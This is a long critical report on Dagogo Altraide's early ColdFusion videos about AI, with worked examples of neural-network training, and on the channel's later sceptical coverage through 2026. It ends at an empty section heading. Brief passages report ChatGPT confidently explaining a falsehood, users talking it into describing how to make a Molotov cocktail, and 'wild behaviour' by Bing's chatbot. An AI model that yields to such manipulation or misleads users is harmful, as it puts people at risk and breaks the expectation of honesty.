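# Dagogo Altraide's early ColdFusion videos on deep learning and AI progress

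## The ColdFusion channel and the ideas its early AI videos explain

ColdFusion is a YouTube channel of documentaries about technology, science and business. Dagogo Altraide runs it from Perth, Australia, and narrates every video. Between 2016 and 2019 the channel released several short explainers on artificial intelligence (the "early videos" from here on), at least two of which passed a million views. The early videos were mostly hopeful, while ColdFusion's AI videos from 2023 on are much more sceptical. To judge that change, readers need some idea of what the early videos were meant to teach.

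Altraide opened the channel on 3 December 2007, going by vidIQ's *ColdFusion YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). According to YesPress' *Dagogo Altraide*, he began with mobile phone reviews and app guides and moved towards documentaries around 2014. That profile is unsigned, undated and rather gushing, so the 2014 date in particular is uncertain.

The channel's audience has roughly quadrupled since the period of the early videos. In October 2017, Altraide put it at more than 1.3 million in Tubefilter's *YouTube Millionaires*, an interview series with creators who had recently passed a million subscribers, and compared it with the population of Perth, about 1.6 million. vidIQ listed 5.06 million subscribers in July 2025, and OutlierKit's *ColdFusion YouTube channel analysis* counted 5.3 million in mid-October 2026, along with 588 videos and 578.5 million views.

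Altraide told Tubefilter that the secret to making a hard idea sound simple is "the distilling of information". He takes in the material, processes it, and asks "Okay what are they ACTUALLY saying?" The answer may be a translation of the jargon or a useful analogy. Research took about three days for a video based on news and up to two weeks for a bigger project, such as the history of a company's rise and fall. That fits the channel's output. TheTVDB's *ColdFusion* (2020), an episode catalogue, lists 32 episodes for 2017, 32 for 2018 and 42 for 2019, or about one every eleven days in the slower years. The videos on new AI results seem to count as news, so they probably got about three days of research.

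ColdFusion also had a visual rule that no scene should last more than five seconds and that a viewer with the sound off should still have a rough idea of the subject. This format suits pictures and comparisons but leaves very little room for a derivation or for an experiment's conditions and error rates.

Tawsif Akkas interviewed Altraide when the channel had just over three million subscribers. In the notes to *Getting 3 Millions Subscribers on YouTube focusing on Quality*, he credited its growth to "comprehensive, quality work". Akkas later became Altraide's podcast co-host, so his praise isn't impartial.

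AI was one of the channel's many subjects. RokuGuide, a directory of channels for the Roku television device, listed ten categories of ColdFusion video, including finance, energy, medicine, the Enron fraud, and the "evolution and projected future" of artificial intelligence. Altraide's book *New Thinking* also covers technology from the Industrial Revolution to AI. According to the blurb in *ColdFusion Presents*, an Air Force Reserve Command library listing, the book's premise is that each stage of technology builds on the last, so progress becomes exponential.

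### The early videos and the record of them

| Video | Published | Length | Views by March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Deep Mind Explained! - Self Learning A.I. | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| What is Artificial Intelligence Exactly? | 2016 (inferred) | Unconfirmed | 1.5 million |
| AI Codes its Own 'AI Child' - Artificial Intelligence breakthrough! | 15 January 2018 | 6 minutes | Over 1.1 million |
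| Robot Hand Unexpectedly Learns Human Behaviour! - Open AI | 10 September 2018 | 6 minutes | Unconfirmed |
| Who Invented A.I.? - The Pioneers of Our Future | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The dates and lengths of the 2018 videos come from two TheTVDB catalogue entries with one-line summaries. *AI Codes its Own ‘AI Child’* (2020) gives the subject as AutoML, Google's project in which one neural network designs others. *Robot Hand Unexpectedly Learns Human Behaviour!* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained a robotic hand to handle objects with something like human dexterity. The view counts come from *What is AI Exactly* (2019) and *AI Codes its Own AI Child* (2019) by Net Literacy, an American nonprofit that curates teaching material on AI.

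The other three rows are less certain. The aggregator page *Google S Deep Mind Explained* gives the full title of the video on DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no other useful information. Chartable's podcast listing *Who Invented A.I.?* has a short, optimistic description. The podcast consists of "podcast versions of ColdFusion TV episodes", according to Apple Podcasts' *ColdFusion*, so a video of this episode presumably came first, but its date is unconfirmed and may fall outside 2016 to 2019. The row for a ColdFusion video on AI-generated faces is the least certain, because neither a title nor a date has turned up.

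Few transcripts of the early videos circulate. The text of *What is Artificial Intelligence Exactly?* exists in two blog reposts with the same title, from 2019 and 2020, and neither blogger explains where it came from. The video's 2016 date is an inference from the narration, in which Altraide describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an achievement of "this year".

The text almost certainly began as YouTube's automatic captions. In both copies, the man who coined the term "artificial intelligence" is called "Jay McCartney", then correctly McCarthy a moment later. In a spoken list, "two" appears as "to" and "four" as "for". In the sign-off, Altraide's first name, Dagogo, appears as "go go", though he would not have mispronounced it. These are speech recognition errors, and it would be unfair to blame Altraide for them. A claim that runs over several sentences can reasonably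 be attributed to him, because errors of this kind change individual words and don't produce whole arguments. For the 2018 videos, this report relies on their short descriptions, which establish the subject but reveal little about how Altraide handled it.

### Machine learning and neural networks

For decades, a common way to build a clever program was to ask specialists what they knew and write it down as rules and facts. Researchers call this an expert system. It can work well where specialists can state their rules, as in diagnosing a machine fault, but it works badly for tasks like recognising a face, which nearly everyone can do but nobody can state as rules.

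The alternative is machine learning, which means building software that improves at a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A neural network is one kind of machine-learning system, made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The name comes from a loose likeness to the brain. One of the scientists in PBS's *The Birth of Artificial Intelligence* describes learning in the brain as "updating the weights of the synaptic connections", where reward strengthens the connections that led to it and punishment weakens them. Engineers adopted the word "weight" for the strength of a connection, which in software is a number.

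A single artificial neuron is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose it sorts email, with an output of 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. It has two inputs. The first is 1 if the message contains the word "free" and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book and 0 otherwise. The neuron multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0.5.

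Let the weights start at 0.6 and 0.2, chosen arbitrarily. A friend writes to ask whether the user is free on Saturday. Both inputs are 1, so the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. That is above 0.5, and the output is 1, spam. This is wrong, and the correction follows a fixed rule:

new weight = old weight + 0.2 × (correct answer − output) × input

The correct answer was 0 and the output was 1, so each weight whose input was 1 drops by 0.2. The weights become 0.4 and 0. If the same message arrived again, the sum would be 0.4 and the output would correctly be 0.

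But the repair has broken something else. A stranger's message offering free watches now also scores 0.4 and gets through. Training therefore has to go back and forth over the examples:

| Step | Message containing "free" | Weights before | Sum | Output | Correct | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From a friend | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| 2 | From a stranger | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6, 0 |
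| 3 | From a friend | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4, −0.2 |
| 4 | From a stranger | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6, −0.2 |
| 5 | From a friend | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 6 | From a stranger | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | No change |

After four corrections the neuron gets both messages right. The weight on the address book has turned negative, so a known sender now counts against spam. No programmer wrote that rule. It came out of the examples and the correction formula, and with different examples it would have come out differently. (A real system would have thousands of inputs and would adjust the threshold of 0.5 as well.)

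### Why networks need layers

A single neuron of this kind can't represent some simple rules. For example, no choice of weights lets it reproduce a staircase light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. With both switches down, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so the threshold can't be below zero. With only one switch up, the output must be 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both switches are up.

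Three neurons in two layers can detect when exactly one of two switches is up. In the first layer, one neuron outputs 1 when at least one switch is up, and another outputs 1 only when both are. The neuron in the second layer subtracts the second signal from the first. The first layer therefore gives the second layer signals, "at least one" and "both", that are easier to work with than the raw input and don't appear in it.

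Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio describe it in *Tutorial* as learning "representations of data with multiple levels of abstraction". In a network trained on photographs, units near the input typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later units respond to textures and parts of objects, and the last ones respond to whole categories such as "dog". The network develops these stages during training, without programmers specifying them.

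A wrong answer is hard to trace to particular weights when most of them are several layers away from the output. The standard solution is backpropagation. The units give graded outputs instead of just 0 or 1, so a small change in any weight makes a small change in the final error. The algorithm starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. The network may have millions of weights.

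### Why deep learning took off after 2012

Little of this was new when ColdFusion began to cover it. Geoffrey Hinton popularised backpropagation in 1986 with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, but other researchers had already worked out the underlying method. Holloway's *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* overstates Hinton's part by crediting him with creating it. The technique spent a quarter of a century on the margins of AI.

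The ImageNet contest changed that. Each year teams entered programs that had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The programs were usually scored by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 a deep network that Hinton built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won with an error of about 15%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error of about 26%. Over the previous two years, the error had fallen by only a couple of percentage points.

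More data was one reason it worked then and not in 1986. A network with millions of weights can memorise a few thousand examples and then do badly on anything new. ImageNet supplied more than a million labelled photographs. The spread of digital cameras and the web had made it possible to collect them.

The other reason was graphics chips. A neural network repeats the multiplying and adding from the email example an enormous number of times, and most of those sums don't depend on one another. Manufacturers had designed graphics chips for video games, where the hardware must do the same small calculation for a vast number of pixels at once. The two jobs are nearly the same. Krizhevsky trained the winning network on two consumer graphics cards in about a week. Holloway also describes a 2012 experiment in which Andrew Ng's team at Google fed material from 10 million YouTube videos to 1,000 computers.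 The task was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much hardware the chips saved. Five years later, according to NVIDIA's *Generating Photorealistic Images of Fake Celebrities with Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the chipmaker spent 20 days on a single graphics processor training a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

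After 2012 nearly every serious ImageNet entrant switched to deep networks, and the error rate kept falling, from 28% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for people, according to PyVideo's *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. Sorting photographs into fixed categories is a narrow skill, and beating people at it doesn't mean seeing as they do. But the winning programs had already beaten the human error rate by 2016, when Altraide explained what artificial intelligence was.

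## How the early videos explained AI and why they were hopeful

Altraide opens *What is Artificial Intelligence Exactly?* with what he calls the earliest and purest definition of AI, from the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. He says John McCarthy coined the term at the conference in 1955. McCarthy and three colleagues did write the proposal that year, but the text that Luc Julia quotes in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (2019) sets the meeting for the summer of 1956. A more important problem than the date is that Altraide leaves out the word "conjecture", which the proposal uses to introduce the idea that a machine could simulate every aspect of intelligence. He starts quoting just after it, so a working assumption sounds like a statement of fact.

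Altraide defines AI as a machine that can solve problems people usually solve with their natural intelligence, and says it shows intelligence when it learns to get better at them. The second part of this definition is too narrow to cover IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which he presents as AI later in the video. Deep Blue owed its strength mostly to fast search and to chess knowledge that its engineers put in.

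He then lists the proposal's seven areas of research: simulating the higher functions of the brain, using language, arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, measuring how complex a problem is, self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness and creativity. He thinks that after 60 years researchers have "completed" language, complexity and self-improvement "to at least some degree". His claim about complexity is well supported, because theorists had been working since the 1960s to classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. His claim about language was generous in 2016, and the video itself contains evidence against it. Altraide plays snippets of AI-written scripts, at least one apparently from the short film *Sunspring*, and says they "don't really make sense".

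Altraide takes his account of "intelligence" from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who names five components: learning, reasoning, problem solving, perception and understanding language. Copeland is referring to learning that generalises, which means the learner does better in situations it hasn't met before. His example is the English past tense. A program that learns by rote can't produce "jumped" until someone has shown it the word, while one that generalises can work it out from other verbs.

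This sets up the best passage in the video. Altraide explains that no programmer would know how to write rules for recognising a dog, but a programmer can write software that learns to do it from pictures and then recognises a dog it has never seen. The explanation is correct and conveys the main idea of machine learning in a few sentences. However, he mentions only pictures of dogs. A program trained on nothing else could answer "dog" every time and never be wrong in training, so it also needs pictures of other things, such as cats and chairs. He also speaks of "Google's deep learning", as if the technique belonged to one company.

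### Strong and weak AI

Altraide divides AI into strong and weak. He describes strong AI as simulating the human brain with systems that think, which gives insight into how the brain works. Weak AI behaves like a human without giving that insight. He places IBM's question-answering system Watson and deep learning between the two because they are inspired by human reasoning or the brain but don't copy it exactly.

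The terms come from the philosopher John Searle, who meant something different by them in 1980. Searle's weak AI is the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, for instance by testing a theory of memory. His strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. In Searle's usage, weak AI offers insight without any claim to thought, which is almost the reverse of what Altraide told his viewers.

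Searle used a thought experiment to argue against strong AI. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, matches incoming Chinese symbols to outgoing ones, and gives answers that a native speaker would accept, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer following a program doesn't understand either, even if the program imitates the brain neuron by neuron. Many philosophers disagree, and some reply that the whole room understands even if the man doesn't. Better engineering alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is about whether any behaviour, however good, amounts to understanding.

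Altraide's remark that "we're nowhere near the stage yet" fits the looser usage of "strong AI", meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities, better than it fits Searle's question. Read that way, it was a sober thing to tell a large audience in the year of AlphaGo's victory. He repeats the point at the end, saying that existing AIs are good only at particular subsets of intelligence.

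### Expert systems and AlphaGo

The video's worst mistake comes near the end, when Altraide says that most AI algorithms are expert systems and that "arguably" the first proven exception arrived only that year, with AlphaGo. His own dog recogniser is a counterexample, since it learns from pictures instead of following a specialist's rules, and real counterexamples go back decades.

One is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. A neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and the program learned by playing against itself. After each move, training shifted the earlier estimate a little towards the later one:

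new estimate = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

If the network gave a position 0.60 and the next one 0.70, a step size of 0.1 would move the first estimate to 0.61. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate, and over many games that information spread back to earlier positions. Tesauro later added some hand-designed backgammon features, but the first version played well without them. The finished program played at close to world-championship level.

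The network that won ImageNet in 2012 is another clear exception, as is DeepMind's own Atari player, published in *Nature* in 2015. It received the screen pixels and the score, and it learned 49 video games, one at a time, with the same design and settings. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. This was arguably a better demonstration of generality than AlphaGo, which played one game.

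Altraide's mistake probably came from the blog post he quotes, in which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo "isn't just an expert system built on handcrafted rules". Hassabis was distinguishing AlphaGo from programs like Deep Blue, not claiming that it was the first program to go beyond handcrafted rules.

Hassabis suggested that AlphaGo was general. It used one network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and a search procedure combined the two to look ahead. The first network began by imitating human experts, then improved through self-play. None of this is a list of rules about Go, but a lecturer at Complexity Explorer, an online course site, pointed out that the original program also relied on hand-coded features particular to Go. The lecturer added that for many real problems, nobody knows what the equivalent features would be.

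DeepMind answered much of that objection in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. According to an article linked by the publisher O'Reilly, AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi, and MuZero learned to play without being taught the rules. Altraide was wrong about the history but largely right that the method would carry over, at least to other games.

### AutoML and the "AI child"

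*AI Codes its Own 'AI Child'* is about AutoML, in which one neural network, the controller, designs others. The controller selects from building blocks that engineers have chosen, such as filters of different widths, and specifies how to connect them. The computer builds the resulting "child" network, trains it on labelled pictures, and scores its accuracy on pictures held back from training. Training then adjusts the controller so that choices that led to high scores become more likely, and the process repeats.

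Here is a simplified version with one choice. Suppose the controller picks a filter three pixels wide or five pixels wide, with a 50% chance of each. It picks three, and the child scores 0.92 when recent children have averaged 0.90. One common rule is:

change in log-odds = step size × (score − average) × (1 − probability of the choice)

With a step size of 10, the update is 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises the chance of picking three next time from 50% to about 52.5%. A below-average score would have lowered that chance. The real controller makes dozens of these choices for each child network, which is why Google's researchers needed about 20,000 child networks and 500 graphics processors for four days.

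The researchers reduced the computation needed by searching for a good module on a set of small pictures, then stacking copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet. The larger network's first guess was right for 82.7% of the photographs, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, and it used 28% less computation. This was a real but modest improvement for a search that took so much computation. The show notes of the GCP Podcast's *Cloud AutoML Vision with Amy Unruh and Sara Robinson* list the paper beside Google's commercial AutoML service, which launched two days after Altraide's video.

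TheTVDB's summary of the video calls AutoML "one of the first successful automated AI projects". That is a bit generous, because researchers had been evolving the structure of small neural networks since around 1990. Google's result stood out because it beat the best human designs on a hard test.

The phrase "AI child" is easier to defend than it might seem, because Google's researchers used the word "child" themselves. But the metaphor suggests that the child will grow up to be the same sort of thing as its parent, whereas AutoML's child sorts photographs and can't design anything. Net Literacy wrongly told its readers that AutoML "has learned how to replicate itself", although the same sentence goes on to describe the controller and child correctly. "Codes" is also misleading, because the controller chose among parts that people had already programmed.

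An AI system that improved itself through the models it designed would be a much bigger development. In *NNGPT*, Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues (2025) attempt something closer to this, using a language model to generate neural networks that then extend the system's dataset. Seven years after Altraide's video, they still call self-improving AI "a fundamental challenge".

### The robot hand

*Robot Hand Unexpectedly Learns Human Behaviour!* covers Dactyl, OpenAI's system for controlling a five-fingered robot hand. Dactyl had to turn a block in the hand until a chosen side faced the right way. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. This can take millions of attempts, as MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* explains. A physical robot would take too long and might wear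 out or do damage by thrashing about.

OpenAI therefore trained the system in simulation. According to the World Economic Forum's *This AI-operated robotic hand moves with "unprecedented dexterity"* (2018), the system needed more than a century's worth of practice, which many computers running in parallel could provide in about two days. But no simulation matches reality exactly, and a program trained with one level of friction may drop the block when the real friction is slightly different.

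The researchers' solution was to vary the simulation on purpose, changing the size of the cube, how slippery it was, the colours of its sides and even the strength of gravity, as My TechDecisions describes. A program that works in thousands of slightly different simulations has a good chance of working in the real world. In OpenAI's tests, the physical hand typically managed 13 rotations in a row before it dropped the cube or got stuck, compared with zero when the researchers trained it without the variations.

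Altraide's title has some basis. The hand developed several grips that people use, although nobody had shown it any human examples. Its grips also differed from people's in that it often pinched the block with its little finger, which moves more freely than the robot's other fingers. But TheTVDB's summary credits the hand with "human level dexterity", and 13 successes between failures on one task falls far short of that. OpenAI itself used the word "unprecedented", comparing the hand with earlier robots.

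In 2019 OpenAI trained the robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The simulated practice rose to 13,000 years, according to *Cube Controversy*, and a conventional algorithm chose the turns, so the system learned only how to make them with the fingers. The hand solved the hardest scrambles about one time in five. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, partly because data for training robots was much scarcer than text.

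### AI-generated faces

The faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN). The image-making half, the generator, starts from random numbers. The other half, the discriminator, gives each picture, real or generated, a probability of being real. A single score drives the training of both:

score = average of log(probability given to real pictures) + average of log(1 − probability given to fakes)

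If the discriminator gives real pictures 0.9 and fakes 0.1, the score is about −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, the score is about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the score and the generator to lower it. As the discriminator gets better at spotting flaws, the generator gets more useful corrections. The process can also stall. Scientific American notes that when the generator stops improving, the discriminator does too.

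Nvidia's researchers dealt with this in a 2017 paper by first training both networks on tiny, blurred images, where a face is little more than a patch of light on a dark background. They then added layers for finer and finer detail. According to Scientific American, this roughly halved the training time. The final images were 1,024 pixels on each side, and the team had to clean up and enlarge 30,000 celebrity photographs to get training images that sharp.

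The 2018 paper introduced StyleGAN, which added control by giving the generator separate instructions at each level of detail. A user can therefore take pose and face shape from one generated face and colouring from another. The abstract, which ZME Science (2018) quotes, describes an "unsupervised separation" of attributes like pose from random detail like freckles. Nobody labelled the photographs with such attributes. ZME Science's own explanation, that Nvidia "taught" the network styles such as glasses and different ages, leaves out this more surprising fact.

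### The case for hope

The hopeful view in these videos rests on the ideas that methods which work on one problem will work on others and that progress builds on itself. Altraide takes the first idea from Hassabis, who hoped that AlphaGo's methods could one day help with problems from "climate modelling to complex disease analysis". Hassabis had long held this ambition, and in a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), two weeks before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, he described DeepMind's mission as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else".

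This optimism looks much better founded now than a cautious viewer would have guessed in 2016. DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, and in 2022 the new system found some that mathematicians had missed. The company's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins so well that Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. DeepMind's weather models have beaten leading conventional forecasts on most measures.

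Altraide told viewers that the algorithms AlphaGo used could be the basis for solving such problems, but AlphaFold works differently. Unlike AlphaGo, it doesn't play against itself or search through moves, and it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out. Deep learning in general carried over from AlphaGo, along with the people who were good at it. Hassabis's hope held up well for disease research and less directly for climate, since a ten-day weather forecast isn't a climate model. In both cases, the progress came by a different route from the one in the video.

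The second idea, compounding, runs through Altraide's book *Cold Fusion Presents: New Thinking*, and the opening chapter gives a good example. He writes that Thomas Newcomen's steam pump gave James Watt something to improve, Watt's separate condenser cut fuel use by 75%, and high-pressure engines then made the locomotive possible. Altraide doesn't dwell on the warning in this history. By his account, Watt's patents kept others from building higher-pressure versions until 1800, so the pace of progress depended on law as well as invention.

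This doesn't necessarily amount to *constant acceleration*. In a Goodreads review of Altraide's *New Thinking* (2019), Alain Lefebvre complained that the book presents acceleration as self-evident and never explains it. The objection seems fair, because the book is a history of successes and has no chapters on technologies that stalled. Other reviewers found factual errors, including the claim that Elon Musk named Tesla, though 78% of raters gave the book four or five stars.

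Altraide's own forecasts were fairly modest. Tubefilter asked him in October 2017 what was coming over the next few years, and he gave no dates:

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personal AI helpers | Correct. Subscribers can buy agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases for them |
| Phones as powerful as 2017 PCs | Largely correct. Apple has based its computers' processors on its phone designs since 2020 |
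| Combined VR and AR glasses as light as sunglasses | Not yet. Light glasses with small displays exist, but they don't do virtual reality |
| Better batteries, driven by electric cars | Correct. Battery packs cost roughly half as much as in 2017 |

The AI forecast is less impressive if "helper" only meant a voice assistant, since Siri and Alexa were already available. But those mostly set timers and answered simple questions. If Altraide meant something that could take over a task from a person, he predicted it about five years before ChatGPT.

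### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

Altraide doesn't mention jobs, misuse, deepfakes or loss of control in the 2016 video. Leaving out deepfakes is understandable, because the word only came into use in late 2017, but people were already debating the other risks. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the danger of losing control of advanced AI, was a bestseller in 2014. A short video on definitions can reasonably leave these risks out, but Altraide went beyond definitions when he included Hassabis's hopes about climate and disease.

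The one-line summaries of the two 2018 videos don't mention any risks either, though that is weak evidence about the videos themselves. People voiced worries about the generated faces almost at once. Soon after Nvidia released StyleGAN's code in February 2019, the Uber engineer Philip Wang used it to build a website that showed a new fake face at every visit. Wang wanted to "raise some public awareness" of the technology, Synced (2019) reported, and some visitors found the faces creepy.

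When discussing steam in the first chapter of the book, Altraide writes that machines ended the work of carrying water out of flooded mines, and that factories then created "new employment opportunities" in the cities. In those opening pages he doesn't mention anyone who was worse off.

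## The later sceptical coverage and where it parts from the early videos

Altraide's first long video on ChatGPT, *It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I.*, covered job losses and misuse, which his 2016 explainer had left out. The Reflex, a site that reposts ColdFusion videos, dates it to 2022. Altraide mentions a Chinese rule of 13 December in the video, so it probably came out in the last weeks of that year.

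Full transcripts of the later videos are as scarce as those of the early ones. The best substitutes are the channel's own descriptions, which TheTVDB seems to copy word for word, and machine-generated summaries, which are fuller but sometimes garble details.

TwinMind's *It’s Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)* is one of these machine summaries. According to the summary, Altraide thought ChatGPT could let one person do the work of ten, and he called it a truly disruptive technology, unlike the tech industry's scams. He also explained the new part of its training, in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt and training then rewarded the model for answers like the ones they preferred. The summary also says ChatGPT was 100 times smaller than its predecessor GPT-3, which looks like a mix-up. OpenAI had shown that people preferred a small model trained this way to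 the full-size GPT-3, but it never said ChatGPT was that small.

Altraide's video was admiring, but he listed many of ChatGPT's faults. It had confidently explained why a kilogram of beef weighs more than a kilogram of compressed air, and users had talked it into describing how to make a Molotov cocktail. Altraide also thought it was too expensive for mass use. At about five cents an answer, handling Google's 8.5 billion daily searches would cost $425 million a day. The cost of an answer later fell steeply, which weakened that objection. His guess that AI video would be unrecognisably better within two years was, if anything, cautious. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora 14 months later, and ColdFusion wrote that "the future has arrived" in the description of its Sora episode.

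### How the coverage changed

The dates below come from TheTVDB for 2023 and 2024, TheTVDB's *Season 2025* for 2025 and the site's episode pages for 2026.

| Date | Video | What the channel's description conveys |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2023 | ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem | Political bias in ChatGPT, and wild behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
| 27 March 2023 | AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think | GPT-4 and others in "two weeks that changed the world" |
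| 15 April 2024 | AI Deception: How Tech Companies Are Fooling Us | AI is useful, but hype has harmed the tech industry |
| 20 May 2024 | ChatGPT Can Now Talk Like a Human | A voice assistant unlike earlier ones |
| 19 September 2024 | Are we all wrong about AI? | No description |
| 8 July 2025 | Builder.ai - The Greatest AI Scam in History | Lies and deceptive marketing |
| 30 September 2025 | Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong | AI has disrupted some jobs, but firms that rushed to adopt it have regrets |
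| 13 February 2026 | AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study) | AI may transform the world, "just not yet" |
| 21 February 2026 | OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble | Competition, departures and huge losses |
| 8 June 2026 | Why Building AI Data Centres Isn't Working Anymore | Delays, cancellations and harm to communities |
| Mid-2026 (inferred) | The AI Industry is a Complete Mess | No description found |

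The coverage grew more sceptical gradually, with many reversals. The complaint about ChatGPT's serious problem came five weeks before the excitement over GPT-4, and the coverage was admiring again a month after *AI Deception*. The sceptical titles of *Are we all wrong about AI?* and *The AI Industry is a Complete Mess* are weak evidence of what those videos argue.

### The argument about hype

The machine-generated summary of *AI Deception* opens with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "machine" of 1770 with a man hidden inside. Altraide compares it to Amazon's Just Walk Out, which lets shoppers leave a store without going through a checkout. Amazon promoted it as AI while about a thousand people in India watched and labelled video.

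The general argument is good. Customers and investors usually can't see how a product works, so a company can benefit from the label "AI" whether or not software does the work. As corporate investment in AI rises, firms without an AI product feel pressure to announce one, and the result is called AI washing. Some firms then replace staff with a half-finished product, so the exaggeration harms workers and customers.

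Just Walk Out isn't the best example, though. Amazon replied that its staff mostly labelled footage to improve the system and checked only a minority of purchases. Machine-learning systems of this kind need labelled examples, so using human labellers doesn't by itself prove fraud. Builder.ai, a London startup that promised to build apps with AI, fits the argument better. It collapsed in 2025 after reporting several times its actual revenue. In *Builder.ai*, Altraide (2025) describes investors losing "billions of dollars", but the company had raised only around $450 million.

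Nearly three months later he made a video about firms that had replaced staff with AI. A repost of it, titled *Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI*, includes his source list. The sources include a report on a bank that replaced workers with a chatbot and then rehired them, and one on Taco Bell reconsidering voice AI at its drive-throughs. Of the 20 separate links, eight go to the *Telegraph* and none to a research paper. He cites a much-discussed MIT report on failed AI pilots only through press coverage and Reddit. News reports like these can show that some companies regretted replacing people, but not how many did, because chatbots that work without problems rarely make the news.

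### Can AI do the work?

The February 2026 video on AI and jobs had firmer evidence. It used the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, according to human judges. Summify's *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)* describes 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as video, architecture and game design, at an average price of about $630. Each agent received the same brief and files as the professional. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 3.75% of the projects.

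This is a much better test of commercial usefulness than an exam, and Altraide was right to give it a large audience. His title goes too far, because these freelance projects come with a fixed brief, whereas most jobs also involve working out what the client wants. Work that falls short of professional quality may also still save a professional some time.

The bigger problem is how quickly the figure went out of date:

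| When | Best agent | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| In the February 2026 video | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first figure is from Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the third from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The project counts are calculated from the percentages. Nine months after Altraide reported a failure rate of 96%, the best agent's failure rate was 59%.

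Some of the improvement came from giving agents better working conditions. By mid-2026 the index allowed each one up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. But an employer could provide all of that too, so the later scores are just as relevant to the question of replacing people.

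"Just not yet" therefore holds up better than the title, and better than the most ambitious argument in the later coverage, that AI progress is running out. According to Summify's *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble*, Altraide took this argument from the computer scientist Cal Newport. For years, training models with more data and computing power had reliably improved them. Then OpenAI's Project Orion, meant to be the next big step, failed to outperform GPT-4, which suggested that the method was reaching its limit.

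OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in early 2025. It was better than GPT-4, though by less than the company had hoped for such a large model, so calling it a failure is an overstatement. Newport had a point that size alone was giving smaller returns. Altraide allowed that new methods might get progress moving again, but developers had already done this, mainly by training models on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason for longer before responding.

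Mathematics gives the clearest evidence against a plateau. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939 about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed using other polynomials. The model was Fable 5, the same one that matched professionals on only 38 of 240 freelance projects. A model can be superb at mathematics and mediocre at freelance animation, so a viewer who hears about only one of these abilities will badly misjudge the other.

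Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders, whose promises the later ColdFusion videos tend to doubt, were slightly too optimistic. Altraide therefore had some reason to discount their claims, but discounting them heavily would have led to a worse forecast than believing them.

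### Can employers rely on it?

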